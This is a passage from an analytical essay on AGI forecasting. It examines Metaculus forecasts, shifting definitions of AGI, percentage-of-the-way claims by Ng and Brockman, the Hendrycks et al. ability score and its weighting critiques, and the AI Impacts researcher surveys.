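In the August 2025 forecast, the 68% point falls in July 2029. Forecasters who had learned nothing all year except that the question was still open should therefore have moved their median to mid-2029. They moved it to August 2028 instead. The year's news seems to have made them nearly a year more optimistic, but the passing of time hid this change.

This calculation is rough because Metaculus's forecasters come and go, and some don't revisit old forecasts. But the result doesn't change much if the probability is spread differently. Assuming a constant chance of arrival within each period gives May 2029. The general question also fits the calculation. Its forecasters had put much less probability on the first year, so there was less to remove, and its median shifted later by only three months.

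The October figures fit less well with the theory that obsolete tests were keeping the forecast date late. The median date for weakly general AI came forward by almost a year in three months, though the criteria did not change. Astra had come out in early September and scored 62.7% on a new benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Forecasters apparently thought that a good enough model would pass the old tests after all, or that somebody would finally run them.

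A quarter of the October probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. This can be reasonable because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the winning system and what it can do, even if the judges accept it later. Anyone who thinks Astra already qualifies should therefore put their probability on a past date.

These movements are all small compared with the change over a longer period. The Decoder once reported a forecast of January 2026 for the weak question, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. The 2020 forecast now looks much too late, but the January 2026 one was too early, at least on a strict reading of the criteria, because the question was still open when that date passed.

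### Who is moving the bar

The old contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is one concrete piece of evidence for Ng's complaint that companies lower the bar for AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any model developed before AGI, but not AGI itself. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived, so OpenAI could have gained a great deal by declaring it early.

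Microsoft's interest was the opposite. When it agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the new contract defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to a report by The Information that Kahn cites. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect to break even until 2030. In this case, then, commercial interests pushed the threshold for AGI up as well as down. This is a strange way to define intelligence, because a price war with a competitor could stop a system from counting as AGI without changing anything it could do.

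OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their partnership in October 2025. They agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft's rights would run until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI.

Marketing is a separate incentive that remains whatever a contract says. In March 2023, the same year as the $100 billion clause, Microsoft researchers published a paper describing GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited". At Davos, an interviewer mentioned Altman's wish that everyone would agree we had already "whooshed by" AGI, and Hassabis said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

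When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is a claim about history, not a report that Astra passed a test for AGI. He also thinks the public evidence doesn't show Astra outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI hadn't lowered its written definition, but Brockman's claim was vaguer, and he didn't specify a test for it.

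In March, Huang said that AI had passed a specific, if odd, test. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* reports that by September he was saying we could say we've already achieved AGI "for many tasks". That claim leaves out generality, which was the reason for having the term. Legg suggested the name in the early 2000s for a book by the computer scientist Ben Goertzel and others, to distinguish their goal from systems that could do only one task.

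The opposite complaint is that sceptics raise the bar whenever a machine clears it. Goertzel's book defined AGI as AI that could solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, learn to solve problems its makers hadn't foreseen, and understand itself to a reasonable degree. Someone who read that in 2007 and then used a current LLM might well think that most of it had come true. Metaculus's weak question has a similar history. In 2020, it used the term AGI for a machine that could pass its tests. Metaculus may have changed the label only to distinguish this question from its harder one, but a machine that passes the same kinds of test will now be called "weakly general AI".

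Sceptics can reply that the early tests were bad. In the 1960s Eliza, a chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, convinced some people that it understood them. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed a Turing test in a live competition but could do almost nothing else. A test samples only some of what a machine can do. If a machine passes without having the ability the test was meant to detect, it makes sense to write a better test.

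That defence works only if the sceptic can say what ability was missing and how a machine could show it. Someone who dismisses a test just because a machine passed it has made their view impossible to refute. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has a stronger defence. He and his collaborators at the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, have twice replaced the puzzles with harder ones, but he has kept defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Others can therefore judge whether the new puzzles measure that better than the old ones did.

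The two complaints are about different people, so both can be right. The best way to check whether a particular person has changed their standard is to compare their current definition with their earlier one. OpenAI's charter still sets a more demanding standard than its president's slogan. For years, Ng has defined AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task, so it would be unfair to accuse him of raising the bar because models improved. His definition may still be too demanding to be useful.

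### Dropping the term

Some computer scientists avoid the term AGI because they think nobody can define or measure it. Altman has called it "a very sloppy term". The alternative is to forecast particular capabilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz separates AI that could fully automate AI research from AI that could do every digital task.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. That same year, Metaculus's date for weakly general AI was drifting later. The two forecasts are compatible because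 one is about replacing programmers and the other is partly about an Atari game, but they would have seemed contradictory if both had been reported as forecasts of "AGI".

Specific forecasts are also easier to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little, himself included. He could check his own numbers because he had written down what AI should be able to do by the end of 2026. A forecast that AGI is "many decades away" can't be checked this way until those decades have passed.

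Even a specific milestone can leave room for argument. Outsiders can't observe whether a company would rather give up all its engineers or all its AI, and the company will probably never have to choose. Forecasters also tend to pick milestones they can measure, so there are far more forecasts about programming than about teaching or nursing, and a nurse deciding whether to retrain learns very little from a date for the Automated Coder.

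The biggest loss from replacing the term AGI with a list of milestones is the idea of generality. AI might reach every milestone on a long list, through separate systems or through one system specially trained for each, and still be unable to learn a job that nobody thought to include. Even without the term, a government planning pensions or a student choosing a degree would still want to know when a single system will be able to do that.

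## Progress stated as a percentage of the way to AGI

People sometimes describe progress in AI as a share of the distance to AGI. Ng came close to this in 2023, when he and Yann LeCun discussed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he says AI has just had "one year of wildly exciting progress", and that after another 30 or 50 such years "maybe we'll have some sort of AGI". He couldn't see how a short pause would help with so many years of work left. His letter *AGI Progress Report* gives a longer estimate of 50 or 100 years.

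Ng gave his estimate in years. Converting his 50 years into "AI gets 2% closer to AGI every year" assumes that every year brings the same amount of progress, which he didn't claim. On the same assumption, his other figures of 30 and 100 years would give 3.3% and 1% a year. Using the 2% rate to calculate how long AGI will take is circular, because the rate was derived from the 50-year estimate.

The percentage also depends on the starting year. Ng seems to have counted from about 2022, though in the same conversation he mentioned 20 or 30 years of exciting progress before that. Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956. If we count from then and assume 49 years remained in 2023, 58% of the time to AGI had already passed. The expected arrival date is 2072 in both cases, but "2% of the way" and "58% of the way" would leave very different impressions.

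### Brockman's 70 to 80%

Greg Brockman gave a much higher figure. When an interviewer suggested that OpenAI hadn't reached AGI yet, he answered that he was "basically like 70-80% there" (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) dates the remark to the week of 2 April 2026. Brockman repeated the figure in other interviews that month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026).

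He told Kantrowitz that he was using his own definition of AGI, and that deciding where to draw the line was more of a vibe than a science at the moment. He didn't claim to have measured anything. He expects AGI within a couple of years, and thinks it will still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This definition is easier to meet than Ng's because it leaves out his example of the truck in the jungle.

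Brockman didn't say what starting point he was using either. If he meant OpenAI's founding in December 2015, AI covered 70% to 80% of the distance in a little over ten years. At that average pace, the rest would take 2.6 to 4.4 years. For AGI to arrive within a couple of years, progress would have to be faster than that.

Another of his figures shows why these percentages are a poor guide to dates. He said that new models around December 2025 went from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%. If AI kept improving at that rate, it would do the remaining 20% within months. Yet Brockman expects AGI to take a couple of years. Perhaps he thinks the last tasks are much harder, or perhaps he sees the share of tasks AI can do as unrelated to the share of the way to AGI. In either case, dividing the remaining percentage by the recent rate of gain would give the wrong date.

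At a steady 2% a year, Ng's journey would have been about 8% complete when Brockman said 70% to 80%. Yet both describe AI's abilities in similar terms. Ng wrote in *AGI Progress Report* that AI was far from matching humans but also surpassed them in valuable ways. Brockman calls today's models superhuman at many tasks but says they struggle with some very basic ones. The two men could probably go through a long list of tasks, agree on most of what AI can do, and still give percentages 60 or 70 points apart.

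### Several dates from the same first year

Even if Ng's year covered 2% of the distance to AGI, when AGI arrives depends on how much each later year covers. The table shows five possible paths from the spring of 2023, when the 2% was complete.

| What happens after the first year | Share covered by spring 2026 | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Each year's gain is 2% smaller than the last | 7.8% | Never, though the total gets ever closer to 100% |
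| Each year's gain is 1% smaller than the last | 7.9% | 2091 |
| Every year's gain is the same | 8% | 2072 |
| Each year's gain is 10% larger than the last | 9.3% | 2041 |
| The total covered doubles every year | 16% | End of 2028 |

If the total doubles every year, going from 2% to 100%, a factor of 50, takes log2(50), or about 5.6 years. If it grows by 2 percentage points every year, it takes 49 years.

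The middle column is more worrying for forecasters because the first four paths are less than two percentage points apart after three more years, yet they lead to dates ranging from 2041 to never. Telling them apart by 2026 would require measuring the distance to AGI to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and Brockman's estimate has a range of ten points.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses the Human Genome Project to argue that progress can be exponential. By his account, the project had read only about 1% of the human genome halfway through its planned 15 years, and critics concluded that finishing would take centuries. But the amount read was doubling every year, and 1% is less than seven doublings from 100%. The project finished about seven years later.

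Kurzweil was right that people underestimate this kind of growth. But the geneticists knew that the genome was about three billion letters long and could count how many they had read, so they could check each year whether that number had doubled. AI researchers have no agreed unit to count and no agreed total, so they can't check progress towards AGI in the same way.

### The march of nines

Even a carefully measured percentage can mislead readers about how much work remains. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, describes making a system reliable as a "march of nines". Getting it to work 90% of the time is the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the first. Karpathy made the point in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he also said that AGI was at least a decade away (Fortune,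 2025).

If each nine costs the same, we can measure progress by counting nines:

number of nines = −log10(failure rate)

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and a system that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. If a job requires four nines and each nine takes the same amount of work, the developers of a system with one nine have done only a quarter of the work, even though its success rate is 90% of the way to perfect.

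The extra nines matter most in long jobs. The table shows the chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure, assuming that failures are independent and the system can't correct them.

| Success rate on each step | Nines | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 2 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 99% |

Agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, so real jobs tolerate more mistakes than this implies. Many jobs also don't need four nines. If experienced office workers get a task right 95% of the time, an AI needs only 1.3 nines to match them, and when it reaches 90%, about three-quarters of the work needed to match them is done. A self-driving car needs far more nines because a single failure can kill someone. So Karpathy's rule makes AGI look distant only if AGI has to do a lot of work in which people rarely make mistakes or mistakes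 do serious harm.

If each nine takes the same amount of work and AI companies double their effort every year, each nine will take less time than the last. The march of nines is a rule of thumb from engineering, and nobody has shown that it holds for general intelligence.

### The kind of scale a percentage needs

The success rate and the number of nines always rank systems in the same order, but they give different distances between them. A scale that gives only the order is called ordinal. Places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place could be one second behind the winner or one hour. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing being measured.

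A percentage of the way needs an interval scale, because it compares two differences:

share covered = (present level − starting level) / (final level − starting level)

Progress toward a target temperature can be stated as a percentage, and changing the units doesn't affect it. If water starts at 20°C and we want it to reach 100°C, it is halfway there at 60°C. In Fahrenheit, the water starts at 68°, the target is 212°, and 140° is still halfway.

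On an ordinal scale, where scores only give the order, the percentage of the way to AGI depends on which numbers we choose for the scores. Suppose an old AI, a current AI and AGI score 1, 2 and 3 on some test. The current AI seems to be 50% of the way from the old one to AGI. But we could just as well square the scores and get 1, 4 and 9. The order is the same, but now the current AI is 37.5% of the way there.

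Most people would agree that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 and less capable than AGI. To say what share of the distance to AGI lies between the two models, we also need a unit, such as a year of research or a billion dollars of computing. Brockman doesn't name a unit. Ng measures in years, so his figure is meaningful, but it only restates a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### A definition of AGI with a score

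The most serious attempt to put a number on the distance to AGI is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated person.

To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably measure a shared ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, then broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, and then dozens of narrow ones. One version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues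 left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and based their ten abilities on the rest, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

Each of the ten abilities is worth up to 10 percentage points, so an AI that meets the standard on all of them scores 100% and counts as AGI.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
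|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New puzzles, planning a trip, working out what someone else knows | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation, keeping to a user's preferences | 0% | 0% |
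| Long-term memory retrieval | Thinking of many ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Describing pictures, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, copying a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a mouse pointer | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The points are divided further among narrow abilities. On retrieval, for example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned four of the six points for producing ideas quickly and none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

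The scoring relies on human judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but no fixed set of questions produces the score automatically. Anyone can test a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and different people may reach different totals. As with Ng's Turing-AGI Test, the lack of fixed questions makes it harder for companies to train their models on the exact test, but also makes scores harder to compare.

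"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI by the abilities of a mind and states that its score doesn't directly predict how much work AI can automate. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it could do 57% of jobs.

Equal gains in the total also don't obviously represent equal progress. Recognising letters in words is worth one point, and so is planning, but nothing in the scoring shows that the two take equal amounts of research. The ten points for memory storage might take longer to earn than the ten for reading and writing, or most of the memory points might come at once from a single discovery.

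### Turning the score into a date

The score rose by 30 points in the roughly 2.4 years between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 12.5 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 3.4 years, and AI would reach 100% in early 2029.

But many other curves pass through the same two points as the straight line, and they give very different dates, even for a score of 95%. On the straight line, AI will reach 95% in August 2028. If the score instead keeps multiplying at the same rate, AI will reach 95% in the spring of 2027. If developers close the same fraction of the remaining gap every year, AI won't reach 95% until 2035 and will never quite reach 100%.

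The table gives reason to doubt the straight line. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, which together supplied a third of the gain, so those abilities can't add anything more. Another third came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Of the 43 missing points, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on any of those. To keep the total rising at 12.5 points a year, developers will have to improve abilities whose scores didn't rise in 2.4 years.

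A score for a newer model would help settle this. The straight line puts the best model of October 2026 at about 72%, but the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still uses the original scores for both models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5 when connected to suitable tools, especially on memory, but highly doubts it would reach 100%.

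### The average and the weakest ability

An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. An AI with perfect scores on nine abilities and no ability to store new memories would score 90%, which sounds very close to AGI. It could translate a page, but it couldn't carry out a project that depends on what it learned last month.

If the overall score is instead the score of the weakest ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0%, because neither earned any points for memory storage. The measured rate of progress is then also zero, so the calculation gives no date for AGI. This way of scoring can't show any progress until memory storage improves, however much the other nine abilities do, so a rate of zero doesn't mean AGI is infinitely far away.

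Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a measure between these extremes. He uses a family of averages that penalize weak abilities to different degrees. The ordinary average is the most lenient he considers. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is harsher, and the harmonic mean is harsher still. The total he used for GPT-5, an earlier figure of 58%, falls to 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. His final measure averages the results across the whole range of harshness, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. A straight line through those two numbers reaches 100% in 2036, about seven years later than one through the original scores.

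Fourati is right that an ordinary average hides the problem, but his numbers depend heavily on how he handled scores of zero. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so he got 16% for GPT-5 only by replacing its zero with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%.

The geometric mean is also highly sensitive to small improvements in a very weak ability. If GPT-5 had earned 1% of the available marks for memory storage instead of none, its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 39%. Earning 30% of the marks would have raised it only to 54%. But Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points and describe memory storage as "near 0%", so the difference between 0% and 1% may be only rounding.

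Fourati supports his measure by noting that its results are close to the models' scores on some hard reasoning benchmarks. For example, GPT-5's strongest version scored roughly 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to his 24% for GPT-5 than to the 58%. This is weak evidence, because benchmark designers can raise or lower scores by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

Which average makes sense depends on how people will use the AI. For short, separate tasks, a missing ability matters only when a task needs it, so something like the ordinary average is reasonable. But in a job lasting months, one missing ability can ruin the rest of the work. Since AGI is meant to do both, I expect most definitions to require a minimum level of every ability.

 

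### Who chooses the weights

Weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice, and other weights give different scores and dates from the same test results. Suppose we triple the weight of memory storage to 30%, because so much work depends on it, and split the other 70% equally among the remaining nine abilities. GPT-5's score falls to 44%, and a straight line from GPT-4's score through GPT-5's reaches 100% in the spring of 2031. If we instead double the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, GPT-5 scores 66% and the line reaches 100% in December 2027.

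*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the framework on these grounds. Psychologists outside the AI industry set the list of human abilities, so AI companies can't easily change it. But whoever applies the framework still chooses the weights, the rule for combining the scores and the conditions for testing memory, and these choices can determine the result.

Many AI agents now save notes to a file and read them later. If a tester allows this, an AI's memory score may rise well above zero. With its notes, the AI might correctly answer "What topic did we discuss yesterday?", even though its network hasn't changed since training. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that putting everything into a model's working memory takes a lot of computation and fails when a task builds up weeks of information.

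The paper already concedes much of the criticism. It weights its ten scores equally to emphasise breadth, but says other weights could be reasonable. It also warns that the total could be misleading, since an AI could score 90% and still have amnesia, and recommends publishing all ten scores alongside it. These caveats are sensible, but they make it hard to defend "57% of the way to AGI" as a measurement of distance.

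Todd suspects that even an AI that scored 100% wouldn't be AGI, because it might lack abilities that are hard to test. AGI would then be further away than the score suggests, by an unknown amount.

### A forecast made ability by ability

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the framework paper, and the writer Laura Hiscott use the framework to consider what kind of advance each ability GPT-5 lacks would need. They don't extrapolate from the total scores. They distinguish between ordinary research and engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and rarer changes that reshape the whole field, as pretrained transformers did.

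Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research to close almost all the remaining gaps. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while humans average 88.9%. Their evidence is weaker for intuitive physics. When researchers showed models videos and asked whether the events were physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still think ordinary engineering could bring large improvements there, mainly because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

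Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage is the exception because it needs a breakthrough, though probably only one on the scale of the reasoning models. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he says newer models have made him more confident in this forecast.

Each ability is worth ten points, so a model can score above 95% only if it earns more than half the points for every ability. An AI with no long-term memory could not reach that threshold, however good it was at everything else. Khoja's forecast therefore depends heavily on when somebody solves the memory problem, which he and Hiscott call the most uncertain of the remaining gaps.

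This method is better than extending the average because readers can see which step they disagree with. Ng might accept everything Khoja and Hiscott write about vision and hearing and still think that learning from experience is decades away.

### Profiles without a total

The taxonomy Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 also divides intelligence into ten abilities, but it describes an AI with a profile instead of a single percentage. The profile shows how the AI compares with people on each ability, so a very low result in one stays visible.

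DeepMind's team lists social cognition as a separate ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several abilities. They put recognising emotions in faces under vision, for example, and working out what other people believe under reasoning, where it is worth two points out of 100. An AI with very poor social skills could therefore lose only a few points on their scale, while its DeepMind profile would show a serious weakness.

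A profile still needs a rule for when an AI counts as AGI. DeepMind's team suggests requiring at least the median adult's level on all ten abilities, so an AI's weakest ability determines whether it qualifies. An AI that matched the median on nine of them wouldn't be 90% of the way to AGI in any useful sense, because the tenth might take one year or thirty.

Comparing AI with people doesn't automatically give an interval scale either. Suppose human scores on some ability follow a bell curve. Moving up ten percentiles then takes about 4 points on an IQ-style scale from the 40th percentile, but about 16 from the 89th. To estimate a yearly rate from such profiles, researchers would have to test several generations of models on the same tasks and use the underlying scores rather than percentiles, separately for each ability.

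## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

Ng's "decades" and Hassabis's two to three years might both be unusual opinions. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of what AI researchers in general expect. In the first, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the latest, they gave the same chance by 2042. But when Grace's team asked about occupations instead of tasks in the latest survey, the 50% date was 2098, so the estimates depend on how the question is asked.

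### How the AI Impacts surveys work

Grace's team emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the fullest account of the method. For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 names from five conferences and a journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views about AI's future. They received responses from 2,778 of the 18,459 working addresses, or 15%.

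The 85% of researchers who didn't respond to the survey may think differently from those who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues looked for this bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have dominated the results, but most of the dates come from people who haven't studied the question much.

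The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. HLMI includes physical work and must cost less than human workers, so in those respects it is harder to reach than AGI as Ng defines it.

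Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half say how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team then fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve rises from zero today towards 100% and gives a probability for every future year. The team averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

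That date may not match any respondent's own estimate. If half the respondents give HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2040. Averaging also gives people who expect a very long wait a lot of influence over the later part of the curve. The team recorded "never" as 100 million years in 2023, so if a fifth of respondents had answered "never", the average couldn't have passed 80% on any relevant timescale.

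### How the dates have moved

The table shows the headline date for HLMI and for the full automation of labour (FAOL), which is the question about occupations.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported the 2022 survey result, which put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2059. Grace noted that the expected wait had shortened by about eight years since 2016. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the researchers had barely changed their predicted date.

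Over the next 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, researchers' forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the 2022 one, but this probably didn't cause the change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample.

The same people changed their forecasts for specific tasks much less. Both surveys included 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, the expected dates came forward by only one year, and eleven moved later. Much of the difference from the 13-year change for HLMI arises because researchers already expected the tasks much sooner. If they expected a task in eight years in 2022, and its date came forward by one year, the wait was slightly under six years by late 2023, a drop of a little over a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or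 by about a third.

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the team invited 19,874 people and 10% responded. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the team finds people to invite. If these researchers share their bosses' expectations, a more complete sample would have produced an earlier date. The 2042 estimate also predates all the models of 2025 and 2026.

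### Tasks and occupations

Under the survey's definition, an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL arrives when this is true of every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, or very shortly after. Yet in 2023 the forecast date for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, and in December 2024 it was still 56 years later.

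The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is much smaller for early dates. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a difference of ten years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to some differences between the questions. They told only the HLMI respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people answering about FAOL could allow for a war or a ban on AI research. This difference can't easily explain a 69-year gap. In AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 answers, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the averaged HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110. For the possibility of disruption to lower that 80% to 50%, researchers would have to think there was a 37.5% chance of a disaster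 that stopped progress for good.

The questions that came before FAOL may matter more. Respondents first gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of typical office work. If this is why the FAOL dates are later, they could be the more careful answers, because "every task" includes the hardest ones. But a respondent who thinks of a priest or a footballer might forget the instruction to ignore the advantages of being human.

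The curve fitting adds further uncertainty. Half of the FAOL respondents gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The estimate of 2116 was 93 years ahead, so for those respondents it depends on how the fitted curve continues for 43 years beyond the 50-year point.

Grace's team could separate these explanations by giving the warm-up questions about occupations to a random half of each group and the assumption about disruption to a different random half. If the warm-up questions also made HLMI forecasts decades later, they would explain most of the gap.

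The reanalysis treats HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of the same event. It combines the answers, uses more flexible curves and takes the median probability for each year instead of the average. The resulting median date is 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That median is 26 years later than the 2047 date most news reports took from the same survey. Combining the answers is fairer than ignoring the ones about FAOL, but nobody knows why the two sets disagree, so there is little reason to think the true date lies between their estimates.

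### Years, probabilities and shares of the distance

Researchers also gave different HLMI dates depending on whether the team asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, those asked to name years for given probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years away. Those asked to name probabilities for given years put it at 2057, 34 years away. The team assigned the two versions at random, so the groups should have held much the same opinions.

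The numbers in the question may have influenced respondents. Someone asked when the chance of HLMI will reach 50% might pick a round number such as 15 or 20 years, while someone asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years might hesitate to go as high as 50% for something so dramatic. These are reasonable ways to answer a question one has never considered closely, but they don't reveal a settled belief about the date.

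The changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves because the team used the same wordings each time. If a wording shifts the answers by a similar amount in every survey, the effect mostly cancels out when we compare two surveys. Even the more pessimistic half of the 2023 respondents expected a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years expected by the full 2022 sample.

Grace and colleagues also asked for a share of the distance, much like Brockman's 70% to 80%. Unlike Brockman, they specified the starting point. They asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level ability in their own area AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continues at the same average pace, the remaining time is:

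years left = years worked × (1 − share covered) / share covered

If a researcher has worked on computer vision for ten years and thinks the field covered 40% of the distance in that time, extrapolating gives 10 × 0.6/0.4, or 15 more years. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far below the 93 years they gave for full automation of labor (FAOL).

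The calculation supports the earlier date only weakly. It assumes steady progress, but 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 17% said it had been slower. Faster progress would make the wait shorter than 19 years. However, the calculation covers one area at a time, and HLMI needs human-level ability in all of them, so the slowest area matters more than the typical one. The shares are also judgments, like Brockman's.

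Some critics think the answers also contradict each other. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI. Zvi Mowshowitz calls this absurd in *AI Impacts Survey*, arguing that machines that do everything better than people would be vastly better from the start. This goes a little too far, since a machine could meet the definition of HLMI by being slightly better at every task. But many machines that are better and cheaper than every human researcher would presumably speed up AI research, so 10% still seems low.

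### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

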